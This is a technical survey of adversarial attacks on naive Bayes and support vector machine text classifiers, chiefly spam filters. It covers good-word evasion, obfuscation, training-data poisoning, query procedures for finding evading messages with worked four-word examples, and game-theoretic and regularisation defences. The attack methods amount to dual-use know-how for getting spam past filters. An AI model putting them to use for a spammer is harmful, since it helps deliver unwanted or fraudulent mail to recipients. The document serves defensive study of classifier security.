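# Adversarial robustness of naive Bayes and support vector machine text classifiers

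## How the two classifiers read text and how they can be attacked

Naive Bayes classifiers and support vector machines are two long-established methods for sorting texts into categories, such as spam and legitimate email, favourable and unfavourable reviews, or newswire topics. Both learn from examples that people have already sorted, and both classify a text by adding up evidence from its words. Naive Bayes dates from work on subject cataloguing in 1961 and became the most popular statistical spam filter in the years after 1998. Support vector machines came into use for text classification in the late 1990s. The adversarial robustness of either method is how well it keeps sorting texts correctly when someone is trying to make it fail.

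Attackers such as spammers can rewrite a message so that a trained classifier mislabels it, which is called an evasion attack. The two main styles are good-word attacks, which add words the classifier associates with legitimate mail, and obfuscation, which disguises incriminating words, as when "Viagra" becomes "vi@gra". Attackers can also add or alter examples in the data from which the classifier learns, which is called a poisoning attack. Both evasion and poisoning depend on how the classifier turns a text into a number, a calculation simple enough to follow by hand.

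### The bag of words

Both classifiers treat a text as a bag of words, which records which words the text contains, or how often, but not their order. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reduces a short film review to word counts, such as six for "it", five for "I", and one each for "love" and "recommend". With a vocabulary of n words, every text becomes a list of n numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, nearly all of them zero.

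Some information goes missing on the way. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and recast it as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The recast version is harmless advice, yet it uses the same nine words, so the two texts are identical to any filter that records only presence or absence. (A filter that counts would register a second "you", for what that is worth.)

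The number attached to each word can be a 1 for presence, a count, or a weighted count. The usual weighting is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies a word's count in the text by log(N/d), where N is the number of training texts and d is the number that contain the word. With 200 training messages and natural logarithms, a word that appears in all 200 gets a multiplier of log 1 = 0 and so has no effect, while a word that appears in 44 gets a multiplier of about 1.51. Many systems then rescale each text's list of numbers to a standard length, so an attacker who pads a message also shrinks the numbers for the words already in it.

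### Naive Bayes

Naive Bayes estimates how much more likely a message is to be spam than ham (legitimate mail), given its words. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given a text equals the probability of the text given the class, times the prior probability of the class (its share of all mail), divided by the probability of the text. The divisor is the same for spam and ham, so it cancels in the ratio of their probabilities.

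That leaves the probability of a whole text given a class, and no training set is large enough to estimate it for every combination of words. The naive step is to assume that, within a class, each word occurs independently of the others. The probability of the text then becomes a product with one factor per word, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(ham)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | ham)]

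The sum runs over the words of the message. If the total exceeds a threshold, normally zero, the verdict is spam.

The independence assumption of naive Bayes is false for almost any real text. Stanford NLP's online textbook gives the example of "hong" and "kong", which nearly always appear together but which naive Bayes counts as two separate pieces of evidence. In *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Text Classification*, McCallum and Nigam use an argument from earlier work to explain why the method works anyway. The classification depends only on which side of the threshold the total falls, so most classifications can be right even when the estimated probabilities are badly wrong. An attacker can still exploit the double counting. If two words always appear together in office mail, a spammer who adds both to a message gets full credit for each.

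Two versions of naive Bayes are in use. The multinomial version estimates P(word | spam) as the word's share of all the words in the spam, counting repeats. The Bernoulli version uses the share of spam messages that contain the word, ignores repeats, and treats the absence of a word as evidence too. McCallum and Nigam compared them in 1998 on five collections of web pages, newsgroup posts and newswire stories. The Bernoulli version did well with small vocabularies, but the multinomial version usually did better with larger ones and made 27% fewer errors on average. If a spammer types "meeting" ten times, the multinomial version counts it ten times and the Bernoulli version counts it once.

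Both versions need smoothing. Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with three negative and two positive film reviews. The word "fun" occurs in none of the negative reviews, so the raw estimate of its probability there is zero, which makes the whole product zero for any text containing it. Add-one (or Laplace) smoothing adds one to the count of every vocabulary word. The negative reviews contain 14 words and the vocabulary has 20, so the estimate for "fun" becomes (0 + 1)/(14 + 20), or 1/34. With smoothing, the classifier labels the test sentence "predictable with no fun" negative, with a score of 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ against 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for positive.

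Smoothing also determines how strongly a rare word can count toward spam or ham. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained a naive Bayes filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had sorted for them. Words that occurred only a few times, and only in spam or only in ham, shared a few identical weights, which depended on the smoothing constant.

### The linear support vector machine

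A support vector machine finds the weights directly, without estimating probabilities. Each spam message in the training set has the label y = +1 and each ham message has y = −1. A message's score is w·x + b, where w·x stands for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If every word is an axis in n-dimensional space, the points with a score of zero form a flat boundary called a hyperplane. Many hyperplanes may separate the spam from the ham, and the support vector machine uses the one with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training message. If the scale is fixed so that the nearest messages score +1 and −1, the margin is 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, so the widest margin corresponds to the smallest ‖w‖.

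Real mail rarely separates so neatly, and even where it does, an exact fit may be unwise if a few odd messages dictate the boundary. The usual form of the method is a compromise, which Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, write with one "slack" variable for each message. An equivalent way to put it is that training minimises

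½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

where the sum runs over the training messages. Each term in the sum is the hinge loss. A spam message that scores +1.4 costs nothing, one that scores +0.3 costs 0.7, and one that scores −2 costs 3. The loss has no ceiling, so a message far on the wrong side keeps exerting a pull on the boundary. A message that somebody has planted there does the same.

The term ½‖w‖² is the regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and the constant C sets the balance between the two terms. According to Stanford NLP's *Soft margin classification*, a large C makes it hard to disregard any training message, which narrows the margin, while a small C gives a wide margin that fits most of the data.

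The SVM's weights are a sum over training messages, w = Σ αyx, where each message has its own coefficient α between 0 and C. Messages on the correct side of the boundary and beyond the margin have α = 0, and removing them would not move the boundary. The rest are the support vectors, which lie on the margin, inside it, or on the wrong side of the boundary. They are usually a small part of the training set, though their number grows when the classes overlap. C therefore also limits the coefficient of any single message, including an attacker's.

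A kernel lets a support vector machine draw curved boundaries. Training needs only the products x·x′ between pairs of messages, so a kernel can replace each product with a function that equals the product in a richer space, such as one with an axis for every pair of words. This doesn't require constructing the richer space. The machine then scores a message by comparing it with every support vector, so there is no longer a single weight per word for an attacker to find. Text classifiers seldom use kernels, however. Stanford NLP estimates that a nonlinear machine multiplies training time by roughly the number of training texts, and that adding the extra features by hand and training a linear machine often takes less computation. Lecturers at LMU Munich add that a training set large enough to estimate a straight boundary may be too small for a curved one.

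### One decision rule, two ways of setting the weights

Put side by side, the two methods have the same form:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and the verdict is spam if the score is above zero.

For multinomial naive Bayes, w for a word is log [P(word | spam) / P(word | ham)], x is the word's count, and b is the log of the ratio of the priors. Stanford NLP's *Linear versus nonlinear classifiers* gives the example of a classifier that picks out Reuters newswire stories about interest rates. "Rate" has the weight 0.67 and "discount" 0.46, while "dlrs" has −0.71 and "world" −0.35 because they point to stories about currency. A story with those four words scores +0.07 and is narrowly accepted. Adding any word with a weight below −0.07 would cause the classifier to reject it.

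The two classifiers set their weights differently. Naive Bayes sets them one word at a time, by counting. The support vector machine sets them all together, so a word that adds little to what the others already provide may end up with a weight near zero. Lowd and Meek compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter (logistic regression), which they call similar to a support vector machine because it also models the boundary between the classes rather than how each class generates its words. At the same rate of wrongly blocked mail, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam. But when the two filters were put on a common scale, its most negative weight was almost five times as large as that of naive Bayes, so a spammer who finds that word can use it to disguise spam more effectively against the more accurate filter.

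### A filter with four words

Suppose a naive Bayes filter has learned from 100 spam and 100 ham messages, and only four words matter. To keep the arithmetic short, the filter estimates each word's probability in a class as the share of that class's messages containing the word, without smoothing, and scores only the words present. The priors are equal, so b = 0. The last two columns show the filter after the poisoning attack described below.

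| Word | In spam (of 100) | In ham (of 100) | Weight | In spam after poisoning (of 150) | Weight after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 60 | 5 | +2.48 | 60 | +2.08 |
| mortgage | 40 | 4 | +2.30 | 40 | +1.90 |
| meeting | 3 | 45 | −2.71 | 53 | −0.24 |
| attached | 4 | 40 | −2.30 | 54 | −0.11 |

A message that contains "cheap" and "mortgage" scores +4.79 (adding the unrounded weights), which means the odds that it is spam are 12 times 10, or 120 to 1. Now the spammer adds "meeting" and "attached". These are 15 times and 10 times as common in ham, so the odds fall to 120/150 and the score to about −0.22. The filter lets the message through, although it still contains the sales pitch. The filter cannot represent the rule that "cheap mortgage" means spam whatever comes after it, because it adds up the weights, and each good word lowers the sum by its full weight regardless of the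 other words in the message.

This result does not depend on the simplifications. With add-one smoothing, the original message scores +4.42 and the padded one −0.12. The full model in Stanford NLP's *The Bernoulli model* also scores absent words, which makes the attack slightly more effective. There the original message scores +5.82, partly because it doesn't mention meetings or attachments, and the padded one still scores −0.22. Lowering the threshold to −0.5 would catch the padded message along with some extra ham, but the spammer could respond by adding one more good word. For this reason, Biggio and colleagues assume an attacker who seeks the most confident wrong verdict available, rather than a score just past the threshold.

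A poisoning attack changes the classifier's weights. Suppose an attacker sends 50 messages containing only "meeting" and "attached", and the filter's owner reasonably marks them as spam. These messages equal 25% of the clean training set, or 20% of the full set that includes them. After retraining, the weight of "meeting" rises from −2.71 to −0.24, while the weight of "cheap" barely changes. A legitimate message with "cheap", "meeting" and "attached", such as a colleague's note about a cheap venue, now scores +1.73 instead of −2.53 and goes to the spam folder. Re-estimating the priors from the poisoned data would raise the score by another 0.41.

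The attack worked because so few spam messages in the training data contained "meeting". In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) point out that SpamBayes, an open-source filter that combines its word scores by a different formula, also has stable estimates for common words, while its estimates for rare words shift after a handful of messages. The poisoning also spoils the good-word attack, which relies on words like "meeting" counting as evidence of legitimate mail, so "cheap mortgage meeting attached" now scores +3.63.

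The table is not enough to train a support vector machine, whose weights depend on which words occur together in which messages, because the table gives only counts. The evasion part of the example also applies to any linear classifier whose weights have the same signs, but the effect of the 50 poisoned messages on a support vector machine would depend on C and on the rest of the mail.

### Three axes for sorting attacks

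A group at the University of California, Berkeley developed the three-axis scheme that gives most of this field its vocabulary. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues wrote *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) with network intrusion detection in mind, and the group's 2010 article applied the scheme to a spam filter.

*Influence* is what the attacker can affect. A causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack targets the trained classifier by sending it crafted messages or probing it for information. *Security violation* is the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets something bad accepted, while an availability attack causes so many errors, usually by blocking good mail, that the filter becomes useless. *Specificity* ranges from targeted attacks, which concern one or a few messages, to indiscriminate attacks, which aim to raise errors in general. The 2010 article combines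 the axes roughly as follows.

| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Mistrain the filter to pass one planned spam | Mistrain it to pass any of many variants |
| Causative, availability | Mistrain it to block one particular message | Mistrain it to block normal mail broadly |
| Exploratory, integrity | Disguise one chosen spam | Try many spams until some get through |
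| Exploratory, availability | Flood one person's inbox | Flood the inboxes of a whole organisation |

Poisoning attacks fall in the causative half of the table, and evasion attacks fall in the exploratory integrity row. The padded mortgage message is an exploratory integrity attack, and the 50 planted messages are a causative availability attack. In the 2010 example for the bottom row, a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender, so that bounces, holiday replies and angry complaints bury the victim's real mail. This works even if the classifier makes no mistakes, and Barreno and colleagues found few published attacks of this kind on learning systems themselves. In 2011 Huang and colleagues added privacy violations, in which an attacker extracts confidential information from the classifier, and later reviews have revised the scheme again.

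The scheme covers conceivable attacks, not only likely ones. For the causative integrity row, the 2010 article gives the example of a spammer who mails out the harmless version of the watch pitch before the real one, so that the filter learns its words as ham. A year later Huang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2010 article, judged this kind of attack unrealistic for a personal filter. They argued that it is hard to trick users into filing spam as legitimate, and much easier to trick them into filing a strange message as spam. They made an exception for web mail services, where some of the users who supply labels may be malicious. Poisoning experiments that let the attacker choose labels freely therefore assume a stronger attacker than most personal filters face.

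Training a classifier makes sense only if future messages come from the same distribution as past ones, and all of these attacks break that assumption. Evasion attacks change the future messages, while poisoning attacks change the training data. Barreno and colleagues model this as a game in which the defender first chooses a learning algorithm and the attacker then chooses how to distort the data. The attacker can't distort a message too much, because spam has to stay clear enough to sell something.

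### What the attacker knows

How well an attack works depends heavily on what the attacker knows, and studies differ widely in how much knowledge they assume. Biggio and colleagues list five things an attacker may have: the training data, the features (how the system turns a message into numbers), the learning algorithm, the learned weights, and the classifier's verdicts on messages the attacker submits. Most studies assume one of three levels of knowledge, or a mixture of them.

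An attacker with *full knowledge* has the classifier's weights. In the four-word filter, the attacker would see that "meeting" has a weight of −2.71 and add it to the message. This level of knowledge is often unrealistic, but the case is informative because a classifier is at least as accurate against any attacker who knows less.

With *partial knowledge*, the attacker knows the features and the algorithm but not the weights. The standard approach is to collect similar mail, train a surrogate classifier on it, and attack the surrogate. This is easy with naive Bayes because its weights are ratios of word frequencies. Lowd and Meek point out that an attacker with the exact training data and settings could recompute the weights exactly, and that an attacker without them could approximate the weights from public collections of text.

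A *query-only* attacker sees only the filter's verdicts. Lowd and Meek call attacks that use queries active and those that rely on educated guesses passive, and they note that querying requires a user's access to the filter. Adding "meeting" to "cheap mortgage" lowers the score to +2.08, but the verdict is still spam, so the attacker learns almost nothing. Lowd and Meek's solution is to first find a message that is only just classified as spam. In the four-word filter, "cheap attached" is one such message, with a score of +0.18. Adding "meeting" to it flips the verdict, which tells the attacker that "meeting" is a good word.

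How much the attacker is assumed to know is a judgement call. Security engineers tend to follow Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, and often something about the training data, but they warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker is too pessimistic. According to the 2006 article, a filter that learns from everyone's mail has more data and adapts faster, but anyone with a copy can test messages against it in private. A filter trained on one person's inbox is harder to copy but has far less data to learn from.

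### Where these classifiers still run

Large neural networks have taken over much of text classification. But according to LxMLS's *Linear Classifiers*, a 2026 course guide, linear classifiers are still widely used where computing resources are limited, as baselines for newer methods, and as components of larger systems.

The gap in accuracy can be modest. In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) sorted 16,000 leaked US diplomatic cables into sensitive and non-sensitive. With TF-IDF features, naive Bayes classified 83.9% correctly and a linear support vector machine 86.4%, against 89.1% for BERT, a pre-trained neural network that needs far more computing power to run. Word-based evidence can also mislead. On the raw cables, logistic regression with TF-IDF features scored 99%, mostly because officials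 had left classification markings in the text. After the team removed the markings, it scored 86%.

Lowd and Meek listed Bogofilter, CRM114, POPFile, SpamAssassin and SpamBayes as spam filters that use naive Bayes. SpamAssassin, which mail servers run to score incoming messages, had a stable release as recently as August 2025. It adds the score from its Bayesian test to the scores from many other tests, including handwritten rules and blacklists, so a good-word attack has to outweigh those too. Users and administrators can train the Bayesian test on messages they have sorted into spam and legitimate mail, which gives an attacker one way to poison the training data.

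## Mathematical analysis of evasion

Two added words were enough to get "cheap mortgage" past the four-word filter. For any linear classifier, mathematical analysis can give the smallest number of words that will disguise a message, the number of test messages an attacker needs to find those words, and the weights a defender should choose in response. A proof covers every message and attacker that fits its assumptions, which no experiment can do. It doesn't apply to other messages or attackers, and some of the assumptions below are unrealistic for email.

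### How many words it takes

Suppose a filter records only whether each word is present, and a spam message has a score s above zero. The attacker can add an absent word with a negative weight or delete a present word with a positive weight, and either change lowers the score by the size of that word's weight. To make the fewest changes, the attacker sorts the weights of these words by size, largest first, and adds them up until the total reaches s. If that takes k weights, then k is the minimum number of changes, because even the k − 1 largest weights total less than s.

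In the four-word filter, "cheap mortgage" scores +4.79. Adding "meeting" lowers the score by 2.71, deleting "cheap" lowers it by 2.48, and adding "attached" or deleting "mortgage" lowers it by 2.30 each. No single change is enough to evade the filter, but the two largest lower the score by 5.19 in total, so two changes suffice. A spammer who wants to keep both original words can add "meeting" and "attached" instead, which lowers the score by 5.01 and is also enough.

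The number of changes needed for evasion depends on how the weights are spread, even between filters whose weight vectors have the same Euclidean length. Suppose one filter has four usable weights of 0.5 and another has a hundred of 0.1. Both vectors have length 1, because 4 × 0.25 and 100 × 0.01 both equal 1. An attacker needs 2 changes to cancel a message's score of 1.0 in the four-weight filter and 10 in the hundred-weight filter.

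Let δ be the vector of changes the attacker makes to the word values, and let ‖δ‖ be its size under any chosen norm. The dual norm of the weights, ‖w‖*, is the largest value of w·δ when ‖δ‖ is at most 1. Changes of size r can therefore lower the score s by at most r‖w‖*, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary has size s/‖w‖*. Each norm has its own dual norm, as the table shows for a score of 1.0.

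| Measure of the attacker's changes | Dual norm of the weights | Four weights of 0.5 | A hundred weights of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change over all words (ℓ1) | Largest weight | 2 | 10 |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ2) | Euclidean length | 1 | 1 |
| Largest change to any one word (ℓ∞) | Sum of the weights' sizes | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Spreading the weights across more words makes the filter five times harder to evade if the attacker is limited by the total change to the email, and five times easier if the attacker can change every word count by a small amount. Total change is the natural measure for text because an attacker can only add or remove whole words, not fractions of them.

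If a filter records only whether a word is present, s divided by the largest usable weight is a lower bound on the number of words needed, because the attacker can use each word only once and must then move on to smaller weights. If the filter counts repeats, the attacker can repeat the best good word, so the bound, rounded up, is exact for attacks that only add words. Even weights also have a drawback that the table does not show. No attacker can get a message that scores 2.5 past the four-weight filter, whose usable weights total only 2.0, but 25 changes are enough to get it past the hundred-weight filter.

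The analysis needs a correction for filters that scale each message vector to unit length. Their score is (w·x)/‖x‖ + b, which has the same sign as w·x + b‖x‖. Padding increases ‖x‖, so if b is negative, even a neutral word pushes the message towards ham. If b is positive, a good word does so only if it lowers w·x by more than it raises b‖x‖.

### Finding the words with test messages

An attacker must know the weights to sort them. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how well an attacker can do by seeing only the filter's verdicts. The attacker has an ideal message, which for a spammer is the best sales pitch, along with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. The adversarial cost of any other message is the sum of its differences from the ideal one, each multiplied by a coefficient for that word. The attacker tries to find a message that the filter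 passes at close to the minimum cost, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of words.

For some classifiers, an attacker has no efficient way to find the best message that gets past the filter. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier that lets exactly two messages through, one of which suits the attacker better than the other. An attacker who knows only the worse message can find the better one only by luck or by trying exponentially many combinations of words. The search is much easier against a linear classifier because adding a given word changes the score by the same amount in every message.

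When the word numbers can take any real value, the attack has four steps.

1. Start from the blocked message and change one word number at a time to match the passed message. The verdict must flip at some point, after at most n queries for n words, and the word that flipped it has a nonzero weight. Use this word as the unit of measurement.
2. Adjust that word by binary search until the message sits almost exactly on the boundary, then move it one unit into ham territory.
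3. For every other word, find how far its number has to move before the verdict flips. A word that flips the verdict after a short move has a large weight. If the reference word in the four-word filter is "attached", for example, the verdict flips after 0.85 of a "meeting", so "meeting" weighs 1/0.85, or about 1.18, times as much.
4. Return to the ideal message and change only the word with the highest ratio of weight to price, just far enough to cross the boundary.

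One word suffices in the last step because changing any other word would lower the score by the same amount at a higher cost. The resulting message costs at most (1 + ε) times the minimum. The attacker can make ε as small as desired, but a smaller ε requires more queries.

With presence features, the attacker can only add or remove a word, not change its value by a fraction such as 0.85, and this makes the problem harder. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can ever affect the classification is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. If all the other weights are whole numbers and this word's weight is less than 1, the word matters only in a message whose other words have weights that add up to exactly the threshold. Finding such a message is the subset-sum problem, which is known to be NP-complete.

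However, the attacker doesn't need to know every weight. If every change counts equally, a procedure can find a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from a message the filter passes, then repeatedly undoes a change or replaces two changes with a single new one whenever the filter would still pass the result.

In the four-word filter example, the ideal message is "cheap mortgage" and the known legitimate message is "meeting attached", which differs from it by four changes. The attacker restores "cheap", and the filter still passes the message (−2.53). Restoring "mortgage" as well gives −0.22, which also passes. Removing "meeting" or "attached" would then get the message blocked, so both stay. The attacker next tries to replace the two additions with one deletion, but "cheap" alone and "mortgage" alone are both classified as spam. After six queries, and without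 learning any of the filter's weights, the attacker has found "cheap mortgage meeting attached", which differs from the ideal message by two changes, the true minimum.

The factor of two comes from the step that replaces two changes with one. If the attacker's message had more than twice as many changes as the message with the fewest, some change in the latter would lower the spam score by more than two of the weaker changes in the attacker's message combined, and the procedure would have made that swap. When Lowd and Meek ran an optimised version against two spam filters, the cost was never more than 1.5 times the minimum. Their proof assumes that all changes have equal cost, so it doesn't cover a spammer for whom removing "mortgage" is ten times as costly as adding "meeting".

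### Curved boundaries

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the analysis to any classifier whose spam region or ham region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Both regions of a linear classifier are convex. If a system blocks mail only when several linear filters all flag it, its spam region is also convex, because it is an intersection of half-spaces.

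Their main attack does not use the weights. Suppose the attacker wants to minimize the total change from the ideal message. With D words, the messages within a total change of C form a shape with 2D corners, each of which raises or lowers the number for one word by C. If the filter blocks every corner and the spam region is convex, it blocks every message in the shape, so evasion requires a total change greater than C. If it passes any corner, the attacker has found an evading message. A binary search on C then approximates the minimum change needed.

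With 1,000 words, starting bounds on the cost that differ by a factor of 1,024, and a target within 10% of the minimum, the search takes seven rounds of up to 2,000 queries each, or at most 14,000 queries. For a linear filter, the attacker can rule out half the directions at the outset, which reduces the maximum to 7,000. Nelson and colleagues also devised a version whose query count grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Its proved worst case at these values is 14,007, so it improves on the original bound only when the attacker wants more precision or starts from wider bounds. Every method needs at least one query per word in the worst case.

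When only the ham region is convex, the attack relies on random sampling inside that region, and the number of queries grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of words. For 1,000 words, this is on the order of 10¹⁵ queries, ignoring constant factors, which is too many to be useful to a spammer even though the growth is polynomial.

The choice of cost function matters even more. Nelson and colleagues proved that when the cost is straight-line distance and the spam region is convex, every method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. For 100 words and a 10% tolerance, their formula gives about 10³⁷ queries. This result does not protect linear filters, because an attacker can estimate their weights directly with Lowd and Meek's method. Nelson and colleagues list evasion of support vector machines with kernels as an open problem.

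These results assume a fixed filter that consistently reports its true decisions and an attacker who can set word feature values to any real number. Email attackers have to send actual messages, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally difficult to construct a message that produces a desired set of feature values. Their attack is also conspicuous because every query is a slightly altered copy of the attacker's spam.

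### A filter that anticipates the spammer

The analysis so far assumes a fixed filter. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game with gains and losses for each side. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each spam that gets through and loses some for each change made to it. The filter's owner gains from correct classifications and loses from errors, with a much larger loss for blocking legitimate mail than for letting spam through.

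Those losses set the threshold. In their experiments, a correct verdict scored 1, a missed spam −1, and a blocked legitimate message −10, −100 or −1,000. The filter should then block a message only if the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5, 50.5 or 500.5 to 1, respectively. A larger penalty for blocking legitimate mail therefore makes evasion easier. In the four-word filter, the odds for "cheap mortgage" are 120 to 1, so the spammer needs two good words at the lowest threshold, one at the middle threshold and none at the highest.

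The sorting rule given above is the spammer's best strategy if every change costs the same, but it can fail when costs differ. Suppose the spammer must lower a score by 4, and can choose a word that lowers it by 3 at a cost of 2 or either of two words that lower it by 2 at a cost of 1.5 each. The sorting rule picks the first word because it has the best ratio, then adds one of the others, for a total cost of 3.5. Choosing the other two words instead lowers the score by 4 at a cost of 3. This is the knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard, but Dalvi and colleagues solved it to any desired precision by rounding the weights and working through the possible totals step by step. The spammer sends the disguised message only if the disguise costs less than the gain from getting through.

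The filter can respond by estimating how often spam would look like this message after the spammer's changes. To do this, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam that the spammer would have turned into the message. In the four-word example, with absent words scored as well, the filter originally estimated that all four words occur together in 0.036% of ham and in slightly less of the spam, which is why the padded message passed. But a spammer who adds good words whenever they help will turn every spam containing "cheap" and "mortgage" into one with all four words. Those messages make up 24% of spam, so the odds that the padded message is spam become 667 to 1.

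Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list, with a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 of the altered messages and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, ordinary naive Bayes missed 408 and the adversary-aware filter missed 164. The simulated spammer always followed exactly the strategy that the filter was designed to counter, so these results are more a check on the calculation than a forecast of performance against real spammers.

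A spammer who doesn't behave as the model assumes can evade the filter. By the same formula, the probability that spam will arrive as plain "cheap mortgage" falls to zero, because every spammer in the model would pad it. The filter will therefore pass the original, undisguised message. Dalvi and colleagues noticed that this effect also has a benefit, since the filter blocks less legitimate mail that happens to look like unaltered spam.

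They also let the game continue, with the spammer relearning the filter after each round and choosing new good words. The two sides never settled, and the filter's performance swung between two values. Once spammers start using a set of good words, the filter learns to associate those words with spam, so the spammers drop them. The words then become rare in spam and count as good again.

### Equilibrium models

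Later work looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) models an email provider and a sender who choose at the same time and whose interests conflict but are not exact opposites. For example, a spammer wants profit, which doesn't depend on the provider's cost of storing spam. Designing a filter for the most damaging possible opponent may therefore be too pessimistic.

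An equilibrium is a useful guide only if there is exactly one. If there are two and each side plays its part in a different one, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad for both. The 2009 paper gave conditions for a unique equilibrium, but the mathematician Christian Kanzow found a flaw in the proof. It assumed that the sum of two matrices with a certain stability property also has that property, which is not generally true. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) replaced the theorem. Its conditions for an equilibrium to exist include convex, twice-differentiable loss functions. The hinge loss is not differentiable at its corner, so a Nash version of the support vector machine has to use a smoother loss.

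A game in which the filter's designer and the spammer choose simultaneously describes spam filtering poorly if the spammer can test messages against the filter before sending them. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) therefore let the designer set the filter's weights first and the sender reply with full knowledge of them. The designer chooses the weights that perform best against the sender's best reply. Such nested optimisation problems are hard in general, but Brückner and Scheffer found a special case that standard software can handle, though it may return only a local optimum. If the sender's penalty for altering a message is the squared Euclidean distance between the original and altered versions, the best reply moves every message along the weight vector, so a single number per message describes the whole attack.

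The theorem assumes that every point in the feature space corresponds to some message, which is false for word counts because they are whole numbers. In the four-word filter, the smallest successful attack by straight-line distance adds about half an occurrence each of "meeting" and "attached" and deletes about half an occurrence each of "cheap" and "mortgage", which is impossible in a real email. A filter trained this way therefore defends against a spammer who can change every word count slightly.

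### Regularisation as protection

A standard support vector machine already has some protection of this kind. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that two training problems have the same solutions whenever no linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly. The first problem minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty c‖w‖ on large weights. The second has no penalty, but an opponent may shift the training messages to make the total hinge loss as large as possible, provided that the sizes of the shifts add up to at most c.

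Shifting a message by δ raises its hinge loss by at most |w·δ|, which is at most r‖w‖ for a shift of size r, so a total budget of c can raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖. The opponent can reach that maximum by using the whole budget to move one misclassified message directly away from the boundary, because the hinge loss rises linearly there. Such a message always exists if the classes overlap. The worst-case total loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus exactly c‖w‖.

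The usual training formula uses ½‖w‖² and the constant C instead of c‖w‖, but the two forms give the same weights when c = ‖w‖/C. A smaller C therefore corresponds to a larger budget for the opponent. If training with C = 1 produces weights of length 1, then c = 1, so the opponent's budget for the entire training set equals a change to only one word in one message. Modelling a spammer who edits every message would mean giving each of the m messages its own budget of c, which could raise the penalty to as much as mc‖w‖. Xu and colleagues consider this too conservative for ordinary noise, and they note that standard regularisation often does better than such training when the disturbance is neutral rather than hostile. Their model also lets the opponent alter legitimate mail, which spammers generally can't do.

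The choice of norm matters more to a defender than the size of the budget. The usual Euclidean penalty guards against shifts measured by straight-line distance. To guard against shifts measured by total absolute change, the defender has to penalise the dual norm, which is the largest absolute weight, and this pushes the weights towards equality. Engineers often penalise the sum of the absolute weights to get a filter with few nonzero weights, but this guards against tiny changes to every word at once, which is the wrong threat for email. Researchers have since tested filters trained to have even weights.

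The equivalence also holds for kernels when shifts are measured in the kernel's feature space. With some common kernels, such as the Gaussian, the training classes are always separable in that space, and the penalised loss is then only an upper bound on the loss the adversary can cause.

### How well the assumptions fit email

The models assign every edit a known cost. Dalvi and colleagues also assume that each side knows the other's costs, arguing that in practice each could at least guess them roughly. But adding text to the end of an email probably costs a spammer almost nothing, and the query guarantees fail when some edits have zero cost. Nelson and colleagues show that an attacker may then have to search arbitrarily far for a zero-cost way to evade the filter, and so can't be sure of finding the lowest-cost one. A spammer who knows one good word that costs nothing to add doesn't need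 the guarantee if the filter counts repeats, because they can keep repeating the word until the message gets through.

These models also measure an attacker's effort by adding up word changes as if they were independent. Replacing "cheap" with "affordable" is a single decision for a writer but changes two entries in a bag of words, so it counts as two changes in Lowd and Meek's model and one in Dalvi and colleagues' synonym model. The mismatch is larger for filters that use word pairs as features. Inserting "honest" into "cheap mortgage" removes one pair and creates two, so a single word can shift the score by three weights, and a bound on the number of changed features is no longer a bound on the number of changed words.

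The assumption that attackers are rational matters most in the game models. The undisguised "cheap mortgage" message gets past the adversary-aware filter because the model assumes its sender would have disguised it. Brückner and Scheffer warn that if the sender departs from the Nash equilibrium, both sides may do arbitrarily badly. Their models also treat all senders, honest and dishonest, as one player with one set of costs. Real spammers have different budgets and habits, and some never test their messages. The sorting rule and the query results depend less on rationality because they describe the best an attacker could do, whether or not any attacker does it.

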